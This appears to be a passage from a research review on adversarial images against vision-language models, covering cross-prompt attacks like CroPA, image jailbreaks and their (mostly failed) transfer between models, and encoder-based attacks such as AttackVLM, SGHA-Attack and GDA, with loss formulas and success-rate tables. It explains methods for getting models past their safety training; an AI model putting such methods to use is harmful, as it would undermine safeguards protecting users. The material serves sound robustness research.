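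### A different prompt for the same VLM

An attacker may not know what a user will ask a vision-language model (VLM) about an altered image, and an image optimised for one prompt can fail with another.

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* introduced CroPA, short for Cross-Prompt Attack, to address this. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) compares it with a simpler attack that optimises the image for a single prompt. CroPA also perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt, but in the opposite direction:

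min over δᵥ, max over δₜ of L(f(xᵥ + δᵥ, xₜ + δₜ), T)

Here f is the VLM, xᵥ the image, xₜ the prompt, T the goal text, and L a loss that is low when the model produces T. The attacker chooses the image perturbation δᵥ to lower the loss and the prompt perturbation δₜ to raise it, so the altered image has to make the model produce T even under prompts that make this harder. The attacker then discards δₜ and uses only the altered image.

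The table lists success rates by type of prompt. General questions could apply to any image, while specific questions concern what the image shows.

| Attack | Prompts used | General questions | Specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 48% | 63% | 58% | 76% | 61% |
| CroPA | 1 | 50% | 64% | 64% | 74% | 63% |
| CroPA | 3 | 64% | 75% | 76% | 79% | 74% |
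| CroPA | 10 | 62% | 77% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| CroPA | 30 | 68% | 84% | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| CroPA | 100 | 69% | 84% | 89% | 80% | 81% |

Even the simpler attack succeeded 61% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' tests, targeted attacks made on one ImageNet classifier misled another at most 4% of the time. The experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a new prompt hinders an attack much less than a new model does. With one prompt, CroPA was barely better than the simpler attack, and most of its gain came from using three prompts.

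*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments on Flamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP and added tests on LLaVA. It confirmed that CroPA transfers better between prompts than the simpler attacks, across goal texts with different meanings and with common or rare words. An attack that simply optimises the image for many prompts at once still did worse than CroPA when given more prompts. CroPA also remained more effective when the prompt included worked examples, and it succeeded more often with more optimisation steps.

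In their replication, Mittal and colleagues describe CroPA's performance on classification and captioning as especially poor, although the original results include success rates of 89% and 80% for these tasks. Differences in the model or the goal text might explain the discrepancy. They also found that success depended heavily on the random noise from which the attack starts. The success rate rose when the attack started instead from a perturbation that moves the encoder's vectors towards those of a picture matching the goal text.

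CroPA is also slow, taking more than six hours to alter 50 images on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. Although its images work with many prompts, they transfer poorly to other VLMs because the attack uses gradients from only one model.

Untargeted attacks can also depend on the question. In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that a VLM may answer other questions correctly about an image altered for one question. They designed an attack for unknown questions and report that it works about as well as an attack on a known question.

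Encoder-based attacks need no prompt. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) presents one called VT-Attack and tests it on captions and on general and detailed questions. The altered images also transferred between VLMs with the same encoder.

### Captions, questions and what they depend on

An encoder-based attack can remove almost all of the vision encoder's classification accuracy and still have little effect on the model's answers. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Cui and colleagues, reports this for LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the stronger of two PGD settings, the encoder's accuracy at classifying the images fell from 42.9% to 0.9%, but LLaVA's accuracy on the questions fell only from 71.6% to 64.8%. With APGD, a variant of PGD that adapts its step size, the encoder's accuracy fell to 0.1%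 and LLaVA's to 68.2%.

This result doesn't show that LLaVA resists the attack, because the model can answer some ScienceQA questions without the image. The questions come with answer options and often with explanatory text. Testing the model with the images removed would show how many it can answer this way.

Cui and colleagues' test on VQA v2, a large set of questions about photographs, is more informative. They aimed the attack at the main object in each image, using its class name. The attack did more damage when the question was about that object than about something else. In one example, LLaVA described the altered image as something completely different, yet answered most questions about other details correctly.

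*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides encoder-based transfer to another VLM into two steps. The perturbation first has to change the target's encoder output, and that change then has to affect the answer. In the ScienceQA test above, the first step succeeded almost every time, but most of the attacks failed at the second.

They also compared the parts of an image that matter most to different models. For LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP ViT-L/14, they took the top 20% of patches from each model's attention map and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.112, about the same as the 0.111 expected from two random sets. Regions that CLIP linked to a caption of the image overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223. Attention maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but hiding these caption-related regions also changed the generated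 captions more than hiding random ones.

Captions are often easier to disrupt than answers, partly because a caption usually names the main object, which most attacks alter. A question may instead concern the background or be answerable from its wording alone. In the CroPA experiments, the single-prompt attack succeeded most often with captioning prompts (76%) and least often with general questions. Success meant that the VLM produced a chosen text, however, so these rates don't measure how much correct information survives.

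The defence *PDA* (2026) also relies on the fact that an attack's success depends on the question. A language model splits the user's question into three to five smaller ones, partly reworded so that they don't name the object directly, and checks the VLM's answers against one another. This should help most when the attack affects only some of the answers. An attack designed to work for any question would leave fewer correct answers to compare.

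Changing the output format alone therefore doesn't block untargeted transfer, whether the target model produces boxes, regions or robot movements. Transfer is weaker when the target's answer doesn't depend on what the attack disrupts, as with a question about another part of the image. A different encoder or extensive retraining may also weaken transfer, but the robot experiments don't isolate the effect of either one.

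None of these experiments between models with different tasks tested targeted transfer, in which an adversarial example causes a particular wrong output in another model. A classifier's target label has no direct equivalent among a robot's movements. When only the prompt changes, however, the VLM can still produce the target text, and in the CroPA experiments it did so most of the time.

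## Controlled experiments on image jailbreaks between vision-language models

An image jailbreak, like the images in the CroPA experiments, has to work across prompts, because the attacker wants one image that makes the model comply with many harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether such an image also works on other VLMs, but in the largest controlled study it almost never did.

### Thirty source models and three groups of eight

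Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open VLMs. They mainly used Prismatic, a suite of several dozen VLMs with different vision encoders, language models and training data. They also built 18 new VLMs by combining six newer language models with three choices of vision encoder.

The researchers optimised each image to make the source VLM more likely to give harmful answers to a set of harmful requests, then tested it on new requests. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim). The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of requests succeeded. As a baseline, they also scored each VLM's answers with the unoptimised starting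 image.

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its source model in fewer than 500 steps, but none of the images transferred to any other VLM. Transfer failed even when the source and target had the same vision encoder or the same language model. The result did not depend on whether the language model had undergone safety training, which requests the researchers used, or whether the image started as random noise or as a photograph.

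They then optimised images on three groups of eight VLMs each. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that using several source models greatly raised targeted transfer between the ImageNet classifiers they tested.

Attacking eight VLMs took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an attacker has too much freedom when choosing an image. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible strings, while a 512-by-512-pixel colour image has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions. With so many options, it may be easy to find an image that exploits the peculiarities of eight models and has no effect on a ninth.

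But the number of options can't be the whole explanation. An attack on a standard ImageNet photograph with a budget of 16/255 has more than 10^228,000 options, yet some of these attacks transfer well.

Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their results with the successful transfer of attacks between image classifiers. Much of that success was with untargeted attacks. An image jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer, so targeted attacks are a closer comparison. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, targeted PGD did not transfer between classifiers either, although the specialised attack OPS sometimes did.

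The VLM study also used fairly simple optimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they state that they aren't claiming transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Their results are strong evidence that standard optimisation produces images specific to the source VLMs, but much weaker evidence about attacks designed to transfer.

### Targets that are almost copies of the source

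To find cases where transfer does work, Schaeffer and colleagues made the source and target models more alike. They used four VLMs with the same CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the same random starting weights in the projector. They trained the source on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and the three targets on the same data plus one or two further datasets.

In another test, the researchers attacked a VLM after one epoch (one pass through its training data), then tried the resulting image on later versions of the same model, trained for up to three epochs.

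| Target | Baseline score | Score with transferred image | Score on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on additional data | about 15% | 40% to 60% | about 87.5% |
| Trained for three epochs instead of one | about 30% | about 40% | about 87.5% |

With additional training data, the transferred image caused roughly 34% to 62% of the score increase it had caused on the source. After three epochs, it caused only about 17%, an increase of 10 points. That increase may be noise, because Schaeffer and colleagues report that scores fluctuated by about 10 points in either direction even without an adversarial image. But the effect faded steadily between 1.25 and three epochs, which suggests that training gradually undoes the attack.

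Changing the number of training stages prevented transfer completely. Many VLMs, including LLaVA, are trained in two stages, the first of which trains only the projector. Prismatic's developers found that a VLM performs just as well when the projector and language model are trained together from the start, in a single stage. Images optimised on a one-stage VLM had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both had the same encoder and starting weights.

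Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point for the second. They conclude that the way image vectors enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer. The comparison rules out the encoder as the cause if its weights stayed frozen. It doesn't fully isolate the projector, because the language models also train alongside different projectors and may end up with different weights.

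In their last experiment, they used groups of near-copies as sources. They had nine VLMs that each differed from a common one-stage model in at most one respect, such as extra data or epochs. Transfer improved as the number of source models rose from one to two to eight, and with eight it nearly reached the highest possible score. The two-stage VLM was again the exception, since even attacks made with eight sources did not transfer to it.

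An attacker could rarely arrange such favourable conditions. When the target was the version trained for two epochs, for example, the eight sources included versions of the same model from earlier and later in training. Schaeffer and colleagues also have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so nobody can tell before running an attack whether a new pair of VLMs is similar enough. The two-stage model shows that a shared encoder and shared starting weights are not enough.

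### Models that merge images and text early

All these VLMs attach a separately trained encoder to a language model. Meta instead trained Chameleon on images and text together from the beginning. Chameleon converts an image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them in the same sequence as the text.

Converting an image into tokens blocks gradients, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the chosen token the same. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a small network to approximate this step and computed gradients through the approximation. One version produces vectors for the language model directly, and the other a weighted mixture of tokens.

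The researchers optimised images on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, using 1, 10 or 20 harmful requests, and tested them on 80 others. For comparison, they also ran the text attack GCG. The targets were Chameleon-30B and a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Llama 3. Each figure below is the share of the 80 test requests that produced an unsafe answer, and each range covers the results for 1, 10 and 20 training requests.

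| Attack | Chameleon-7B (source) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image, vector version | 31.3% to 72.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Image, token version | 27.5% to 53.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Text (GCG) | 17.5% to 50.0% | 2.5% to 6.3% | 7.5% to 41.3% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the images raised the number of unsafe answers from seven to eight out of 80, which could easily be chance. Text transferred better but very unevenly. The string made with ten requests produced unsafe answers 41.3% of the time, while the one made with 20 did so only 7.5% of the time, slightly below the rate with no attack.

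The image results are weaker evidence about transfer than they appear, because the success rates on the source model were measured with the approximation on. In a separate test with one image per request, Rando and colleagues turned the approximation off, so that Chameleon-7B processed the images normally. The success rate fell from 70.0% to 0.0% for the vector version and from 71.3% to 47.5% for the token version. The vector version's images probably don't work on the source model in ordinary use, so it is unsurprising that they fail on other models.

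Chameleon-30B is also an unusually difficult target. Without any attack, it refused 98.8% of the 80 requests, and the best text attack succeeded on five. Rando and colleagues did not attack it with its own gradients, so its resistance to transferred images can't be distinguished from a general resistance to attacks. The fairest test in the study is therefore the one that tried the token-version images on LLaVA-1.6, which differs from Chameleon in both architecture and training.

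### Why text might transfer when images do not

Gupta and colleagues try to explain both negative results with their distinction between attacks on a model's input and attacks on its internal vectors. They argue that text is a VLM's real input, while an image acts like a change to the internal vectors. Such changes usually transfer only between models that arrange their vectors in the same way.

They tested the distinction on three kinds of model. On the classifiers, ten ResNet-18s, attacks on the pixels transferred much better than attacks on internal vectors. Optimising the internal attacks on up to seven networks at once made no apparent difference to transfer, just as optimising on eight VLMs did not help image jailbreaks transfer. Each attack sought a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. The perturbation budgets were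 very large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about 64/255 and the largest would let the attack replace the whole image, so some of the pixel perturbations may simply have drawn features of the target class.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors, 80 in this case, placed before the request in the model's input space. Unlike the vectors for words, these can take any value. The researchers optimised soft prompts on each of eight models and tried them on other models with vectors of the same length. The soft prompts had almost no effect on the other models, even when they worked well on the model they were optimised on.

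They then trained a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters further on three datasets, saving a version every 200 steps up to 800. Soft prompts transferred consistently among the resulting 13 models, often with the same success rate as on the source model. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks partly transfer between closely related models.

Gupta and colleagues tested text attacks on 16 VLMs from the Prismatic suite. They ran GCG on two VLMs at a time, using 25 harmful requests, and tested the resulting string on the other 14. Success on these targets ranged from 0% to 100%, and every attack transferred to at least some of them. Transfer appeared stronger when source and target had the same language model, while a shared vision encoder made little or no difference.

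The VLMs received no image in this test, so it is closer to a test of transfer between language models, some of which began with identical weights. It shows that text jailbreaks can transfer within a suite of VLMs where image jailbreaks did not. But text and image attacks differ in more than where they enter the model. For example, GCG can choose only among existing tokens, whereas an image can vary almost continuously, so the result also fits the suggestion that images offer too much freedom.

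### Similarity scores that do not match transfer

Gupta and colleagues measured whether the language models' internal vectors were alike, using 100 ordinary text samples.

| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Did soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama 3 model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistently |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost never |

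The cosine cleanly separates the two groups, but CKA does not, because some independent models scored as high as 0.99 without any useful transfer. A high CKA is therefore not enough for internal attacks to transfer.

This is a problem for CKA as a predictor, but not necessarily for the explanation. Models A and B from the earlier example, which differ by a rotation, also have high CKA but low cosine similarity, and internal attacks can fail to transfer between such models.

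The high CKA values may also be partly an artefact. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits the centring step, and without it, a component shared by all of a model's vectors can dominate the score. Models A and C from the same example have a CKA of 0.22. If every vector in both models gains a third entry of 10, their CKA is still 0.22 with centring but 0.99 without it. If Gupta and colleagues calculated the scores exactly as printed, a value of 0.99 between independent models may be very weak evidence that the models are similar.

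The VLMs present a more serious difficulty. Gupta and colleagues compared the VLMs' vectors for 100 small photographs after the vision encoder, after the projector and in the language model's last layer. They report that no two VLMs had similar vectors after the projector, but that VLMs with the same language model had very similar ones by the last layer. However, the caption to their results describes CKA after the projector as high for some groups of models.

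They then attacked the projector's output vectors directly, and these attacks transferred to other VLMs. The paper reports that no pair of models had similar vectors at that point, so the attacks should have failed if internal attacks transfer only between models with similar vectors. The abstract attributes their success to sufficient alignment after the projector, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

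The discrepancy probably arises because the similarity score and the attack depend on different parts of the VLM. The score compares the vectors that two projectors produce for the same photograph. An attack applied to the projector's output replaces those vectors, so its success depends only on how the language models respond to the replacements. Two language models with the same starting weights could respond alike, even if their projectors produce quite different vectors for the same photograph.

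On this reading, the experiment helps locate where transfer is lost. Attacks transfer when they enter after the projector but not when they have to pass through the encoder and projector. Attacks also failed to transfer between Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs of VLMs with a shared encoder, which makes the projector the more likely obstacle. The failure to transfer between one-stage and two-stage VLMs also suggests this.

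The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two attacks differ in more than their entry point. The attack after the projector can set the vectors to values that perhaps no image could produce. A direct test would swap the projectors of two VLMs and check whether an image jailbreak then works on the model that received the projector it was optimized on, although each language model would first have to work with the other's projector.

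### Reports of successful transfer

Several groups have reported that image jailbreaks do transfer. Niu and colleagues (2024) optimised images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and claimed that they also jailbroke four other VLMs, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this claim, mainly because of how Niu and colleagues counted successes.

Niu and colleagues counted any answer as a success unless it began with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense could count. They also accepted answers that partly described the image, and some of their images started from a harmful picture, such as a grenade. They reported no success rates for the target models without an attack. Their rate for LLaVA was about 25%, close to the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own VLMs. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one published example of transfer,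 without any image, the answer was almost the same.

Without a baseline, the reported rates can't show whether the images had an effect. Gupta and colleagues point to other differences among the positive reports. Some use images whose visible content carries the attack, such as pictures of text. Others try to produce one particular output instead of compliance with any request, or count toxic language in general. Gupta and colleagues consider it unclear which of these differences matters most.

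*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (January 2026) includes a baseline. Guan, Jin and Wang made adversarial images on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA by estimating gradients from the model's responses. To test transfer, they had the VLMs continue 1,225 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored each continuation for six attributes, including profanity, threats and sexually explicit language. The toxicity rate is the share of continuations that scored above 0.5 on at least one attribute.

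The paper's abstract gives the best transfer result as an attack success rate of 64.18%, for images made on MiniGPT-4 and tested on InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's toxicity rate was already 34.2% without an attack, so the attack raised it by about 30 percentage points. The table gives the rates for all three targets. "Own" means the image was made on the target itself, and "unlimited" means the attack had no perturbation budget.

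| Target | No attack | Own, 16/255 | From the other two, 16/255 | Own, unlimited | From the other two, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 47.4% | 46.6% and 47.8% | 54.1% | 35.8% and 38.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 55.5% | 56.6% and 56.8% | 64.0% | 63.1% and 64.2% |
| LLaVA | 9.2% | 61.4% | 60.3% and 60.7% | 60.1% | 59.8% and 61.3% |

With perturbations limited to 16/255, images made on other models raised the target's toxicity as much as images made on the target itself, to within 1.3 points. If this is transfer, it is nearly perfect, which would be remarkable for any attack. The result holds even for LLaVA, which has a different language model from the other two.

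Alternatively, the particular pattern may have hardly mattered. Many altered images might make these VLMs produce more toxic text, or the runs without an attack might have differed in some other setting. Guan and colleagues report no test with random noise, which would help distinguish these possibilities. However, the source clearly mattered for the unlimited images on MiniGPT-4, where the model's own image raised toxicity by 19.3 points, while those from the other two models raised it by only 1.0 and 3.4 points.

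Guan and colleagues also list results for an earlier attack by Qi and colleagues (2024), which uses the source model's gradients. These results look more like ordinary partial transfer. On LLaVA, the attack reached 52.3% with an image made using LLaVA, but only 17.9% and 20.6% with images made using the other two models. If LLaVA's rate without an attack was also 9.2% in those tests, the transferred images produced about 20% and 26% of the increase produced by LLaVA's own image.

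The same attack transferred much better from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP, with a rate of 57.5% compared with 61.3% for an image made using InstructBLIP itself. Both VLMs use the EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 vision encoder, and Guan and colleagues describe both as having a frozen Vicuna-13B language model. The strong transfer is therefore compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that closely related VLMs can share image jailbreaks, though in that study a shared encoder and language model were not enough for transfer.

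Toxicity rate is also an imperfect measure of jailbreak success. The benchmark asks the VLM to continue a sentence, and a continuation can count as toxic because it contains a swear word. When images from MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's overall rate to 64.18%, half of all continuations contained profanity and only 7.2% contained a threat. Calm, detailed instructions for a crime could receive a low toxicity score, even though Schaeffer and colleagues' rating is meant to detect them.

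An image could therefore increase offensive language in several VLMs without making any of them more likely to help with a harmful request. Guan and colleagues did measure compliance with harmful instructions, and the success rate reached 83.0% on InstructBLIP, but they tested only the models for which they had made the images.

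## Published transfer results for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and similar models

Most published transfer attacks on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and similar models are designed to make the VLM describe the wrong thing, a simpler goal than a jailbreak. Many are encoder-based. Some succeed on more than 95% of images, but the highest rates probably come from attacks made on the target's own encoder.

### AttackVLM and SGHA-Attack

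Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced AttackVLM in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It exploits the way CLIP works. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it gives a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors. The attacker chooses a goal caption and alters the picture until its vector is close to the caption's. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, write the loss as

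L = 1 − cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(T))

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, x + δ the altered picture and T the goal caption. This version is called MF-it. In another version, MF-ii, an image generator first draws the goal caption, and the attacker moves the altered picture's vector towards the drawing's. Neither version uses the VLM's projector or language model.

Wang, Luo and colleagues compared both versions with their own attack, SGHA-Attack, and five others. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs a random target caption from COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and asked each VLM "What is the content of the image?" GPT-4 judged whether the answer matched the target caption.

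SGHA-Attack uses five images depicting the goal caption instead of one. It also matches features from the encoder's middle layers to those of the five images, using each layer's summary vector and the average of its patch vectors. Another term matches the middle-layer features to the caption. The table shows how often the VLM gave the goal description as the researchers added these terms to MF-it.

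| Loss | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only (MF-it) | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Caption and five drawings | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Caption and middle layers | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| All terms | 94.7% | 96.4% |

Matching the middle layers helped far more on LLaVA than on BLIP-2, probably because LLaVA passes only patch vectors to its projector, whereas MF-it directly changes only the encoder's summary of the whole image. An attack on the right encoder can therefore still fail if it doesn't change the vectors that the VLM uses.

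Wang, Luo and colleagues don't state which source encoder they used for each target. They give separate layer settings for ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G encoders, and say they tested these settings on UniDiffuser, LLaVA and BLIP-2, whose encoders have those sizes. They therefore probably matched each source encoder to the target's encoder. If so, SGHA-Attack had white-box access to MiniGPT-4's encoder when it reached a 95.6% rate on that model.

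### The Grounding-Driven Attack

Zhang and colleagues' Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) is untargeted. It moves the encoder's vectors away from those of the original image and its caption, and concentrates the change on regions that CLIP links to the caption. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the source model, GDA caused LLaVA-1.5 to give wrong captions for 55.4% of images, compared with 46.0% for VT-Attack, an earlier encoder-based attack.

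Zhang and colleagues give the perturbation budget as 8/255, but GDA treats this as an average. Each pixel's limit is

ε · [r + (1 − r) · m]

where ε is 8/255, r is the share of the budget that GDA spreads evenly, and m is the pixel's relevance to the caption divided by the average relevance. At the stated setting of r = 0.2, a pixel with twice the average relevance can change by 14.4/255. The other attacks in the comparison had the same limit everywhere.

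The paper also includes results for GDA with an even budget (r = 1), which allow a fairer comparison.

| Target | VT-Attack | GDA, even budget | GDA, uneven budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

Much of GDA's advantage therefore comes from larger changes to the most relevant pixels. Those changes may be hard to see, since GDA scores well on most measures of image quality. However, its rates aren't directly comparable with those of attacks limited to a maximum change of 8/255.

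### The published rates side by side

The next table lists results from both studies and a white-box result for LLaVA-1.5 from *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The budget is 8/255 throughout, though for GDA this is an average. "Wrong" means that a judge model classified the caption as not fitting the original picture, and "goal" means that GPT-4 found the chosen description in the answer.

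| Source and attack | Target version | Measure | Unattacked | Attacked | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, VT-Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | wrong | not given | 46.0% | A |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, VT-Attack | OpenFlamingo-4B | wrong | not given | 99.8% | A |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, VT-Attack | BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | wrong | not given | 27.6% | A |
| BLIP-2, end-to-end | LLaVA-1.5-7B | wrong | not given | 28.4% | A |
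| BLIP-2, end-to-end | BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B (itself) | wrong | not given | 84.4% | A |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, GDA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | wrong | not given | 55.4% | B |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, GDA | BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | wrong | not given | 38.6% | B |
| Encoder not named, MF-ii | LLaVA, Vicuna-13B | goal | 0% | 61.0% | C |
| Encoder not named, SGHA-Attack | LLaVA, Vicuna-13B | goal | 0% | 96.4% | C |
| Encoder not named, MF-ii | MiniGPT-4, Vicuna-13B | goal | 0% | 81.0% | C |
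| Encoder not named, SGHA-Attack | MiniGPT-4, Vicuna-13B | goal | 0% | 95.6% | C |
| Encoder not named, SGHA-Attack | LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen1.5-72B | goal | 0% | 73.4% | C |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, end-to-end | LLaVA-1.5-7B (itself) | CIDEr on COCO | 121.6 | 2.1 | D |

Rows are comparable within group A and within group B. Group C allows comparisons between attacks on the same VLM, but not between VLMs, because the source encoder may change with the target. In group D, LLaVA-1.5 retains little of its captioning ability under a white-box attack, as measured by CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people.

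The same name can refer to different models. The BLIP-2 in the GDA study has a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, while the one in the SGHA-Attack study uses FLAN-T5 XXL and has 12.1 billion parameters in total. Zhang and colleagues list "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" as the download for Qwen2.5-VL, although that is the name of a text-only language model.

None of these rows measures transfer between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The closest is the end-to-end attack from BLIP-2 to LLaVA-1.5, because MiniGPT-4 took its encoder and Q-Former from BLIP-2. The attack's 28.4% rate may not show even moderate transfer, because it includes any captions the judge would have rejected without an attack.

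### How many captions were wrong anyway

Zhang and colleagues count every caption that the judge rejects as a successful attack and give no rejection rate for unaltered images. Some of their results suggest that this rate is high. When they used DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, as the source model, captions of the attacked images matched the original images as well as captions of the unaltered images did, by the average score of five CLIP models. But the judge still rejected 16.0% to 19.6% of the captions of attacked images, depending on the attack.

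A reasonable guess for the rate on LLaVA-1.5 without any attack is therefore about 16%, though the average could have stayed the same while some captions got worse and others improved. On this estimate, the attack from BLIP-2 caused about 12 points of the 28.4%, and GDA from CLIP ViT-L/14 caused about 39 points of the 55.4%.

The same study also tested image classification and questions about text in pictures. On these tasks, it defines success as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, which would make the success rate for unaltered images zero. But the listed rates for unaltered images are as high as 90.0%, so they must be ordinary error rates.

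On the questions about text, Kimi-VL's error rate rose from 8.0% on unaltered images to 56.2% under GDA. But even the weakest of the eight attacks, made on BLIP-2, raised it to 51.0%. Such similar results from very different attacks suggest that the perturbation mostly made small text hard to read. A test with random noise would confirm or rule this out.

### Does a shared encoder explain transfer?

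If attacks transfer because the source and target share an encoder, they should fail when the source encoder is changed. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with four source encoders. SigLIP is Google's image-text model, trained similarly to CLIP. The last column shows how much GDA lowered the match between caption and picture, as scored by CLIP RN-50, which was not a source encoder.

| Source encoder | Captions judged wrong | Above an assumed 16% | Fall in RN-50 score |
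|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 39.4 points | 0.0139 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 20.6 points | 0.0025 |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 18.2 points | 0.0033 |
| DINOv2-B | 19.6% | 3.6 points | −0.0007 |

The closest match to LLaVA's encoder worked best on both measures, which supports the explanation. But SigLIP and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 also had some effect, though neither shares weights with LLaVA's encoder. The two did about equally well, so learning to match images with text may matter more than having the same developer or training data.

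GDA had almost no effect when DINOv2 was the source model. GDA partly relies on a text encoder, which DINOv2 lacks, but this can't be the whole reason, because Attack-Bard uses only image vectors and also did worst with DINOv2 (16.4%, compared with 21.0% to 38.4% for the other sources).

GDA images made on CLIP ViT-L/14 also affected VLMs with quite different encoders. The judge rejected 33.2% to 41.2% of captions from BLIP-2, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. These rates are 16 to 28 percentage points higher than those for the least successful attack on each model. A shared encoder therefore makes transfer stronger but isn't necessary for it.

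GDA succeeded on 99.8% of images with OpenFlamingo and 55.4% with LLaVA-1.5, a gap that is harder to explain because Zhang and colleagues list the same encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, for both. OpenFlamingo is the weaker model and misclassified 54.0% of unaltered images in another test. Errors it would have made anyway can't account for the gap, though, because the attack also lowered the average CLIP score of its captions seven times as much as it did for LLaVA-1.5.

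The encoders may differ, because LLaVA-1.5 uses the separate 336-pixel release of CLIP ViT-L/14. If the source was the standard 224-pixel release, the attack was white-box on OpenFlamingo's encoder but only nearly white-box on LLaVA's. General resistance to attack in LLaVA-1.5 is a poor explanation, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues cut its CIDEr score from 121.6 to 7.9 with an end-to-end attack at only 2/255.

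The SGHA-Attack study provides better evidence that the encoder matters. Three of the VLMs it tested, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, use the same encoder, EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. For each of the eight attacks, the rates at which these models gave the goal description differ by less than four points.

| Attack | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 34.8% | 34.1% | 35.6% |
| MF-it | 70.6% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
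| MF-ii | 82.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| SGHA-Attack | 94.7% | 95.7% | 95.6% |

BLIP-2 uses FLAN-T5 as its language model and the other two use Vicuna, but this choice seems to make little difference for this kind of attack. The comparison is less informative about the connection between encoder and language model, because the three connections are more alike than Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest. MiniGPT-4 has BLIP-2's Q-Former as well as a linear projection, although they present it as using the projection instead of a Q-Former.

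### Why descriptions may transfer when jailbreaks do not

In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, image jailbreaks failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder. One hypothesis is that a false description needs only the visual features that the models share, while a jailbreak also depends on details of the projector and language model that differ between VLMs. For example, if an encoder represents a picture of a dog much as it represents a picture of a bus, any VLM trained to describe that encoder's output should mention a bus.

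The similar rates for the three EVA-CLIP models support this hypothesis, because the attacks needed no access to their language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that the encoder strongly affects how vulnerable descriptions are. When they replaced only LLaVA-1.5's encoder with a robustly trained one, the model's CIDEr score under a white-box attack at 4/255 rose from 4.1 to 48.1, but its score on unaltered images fell from 121.6 to 105.3.

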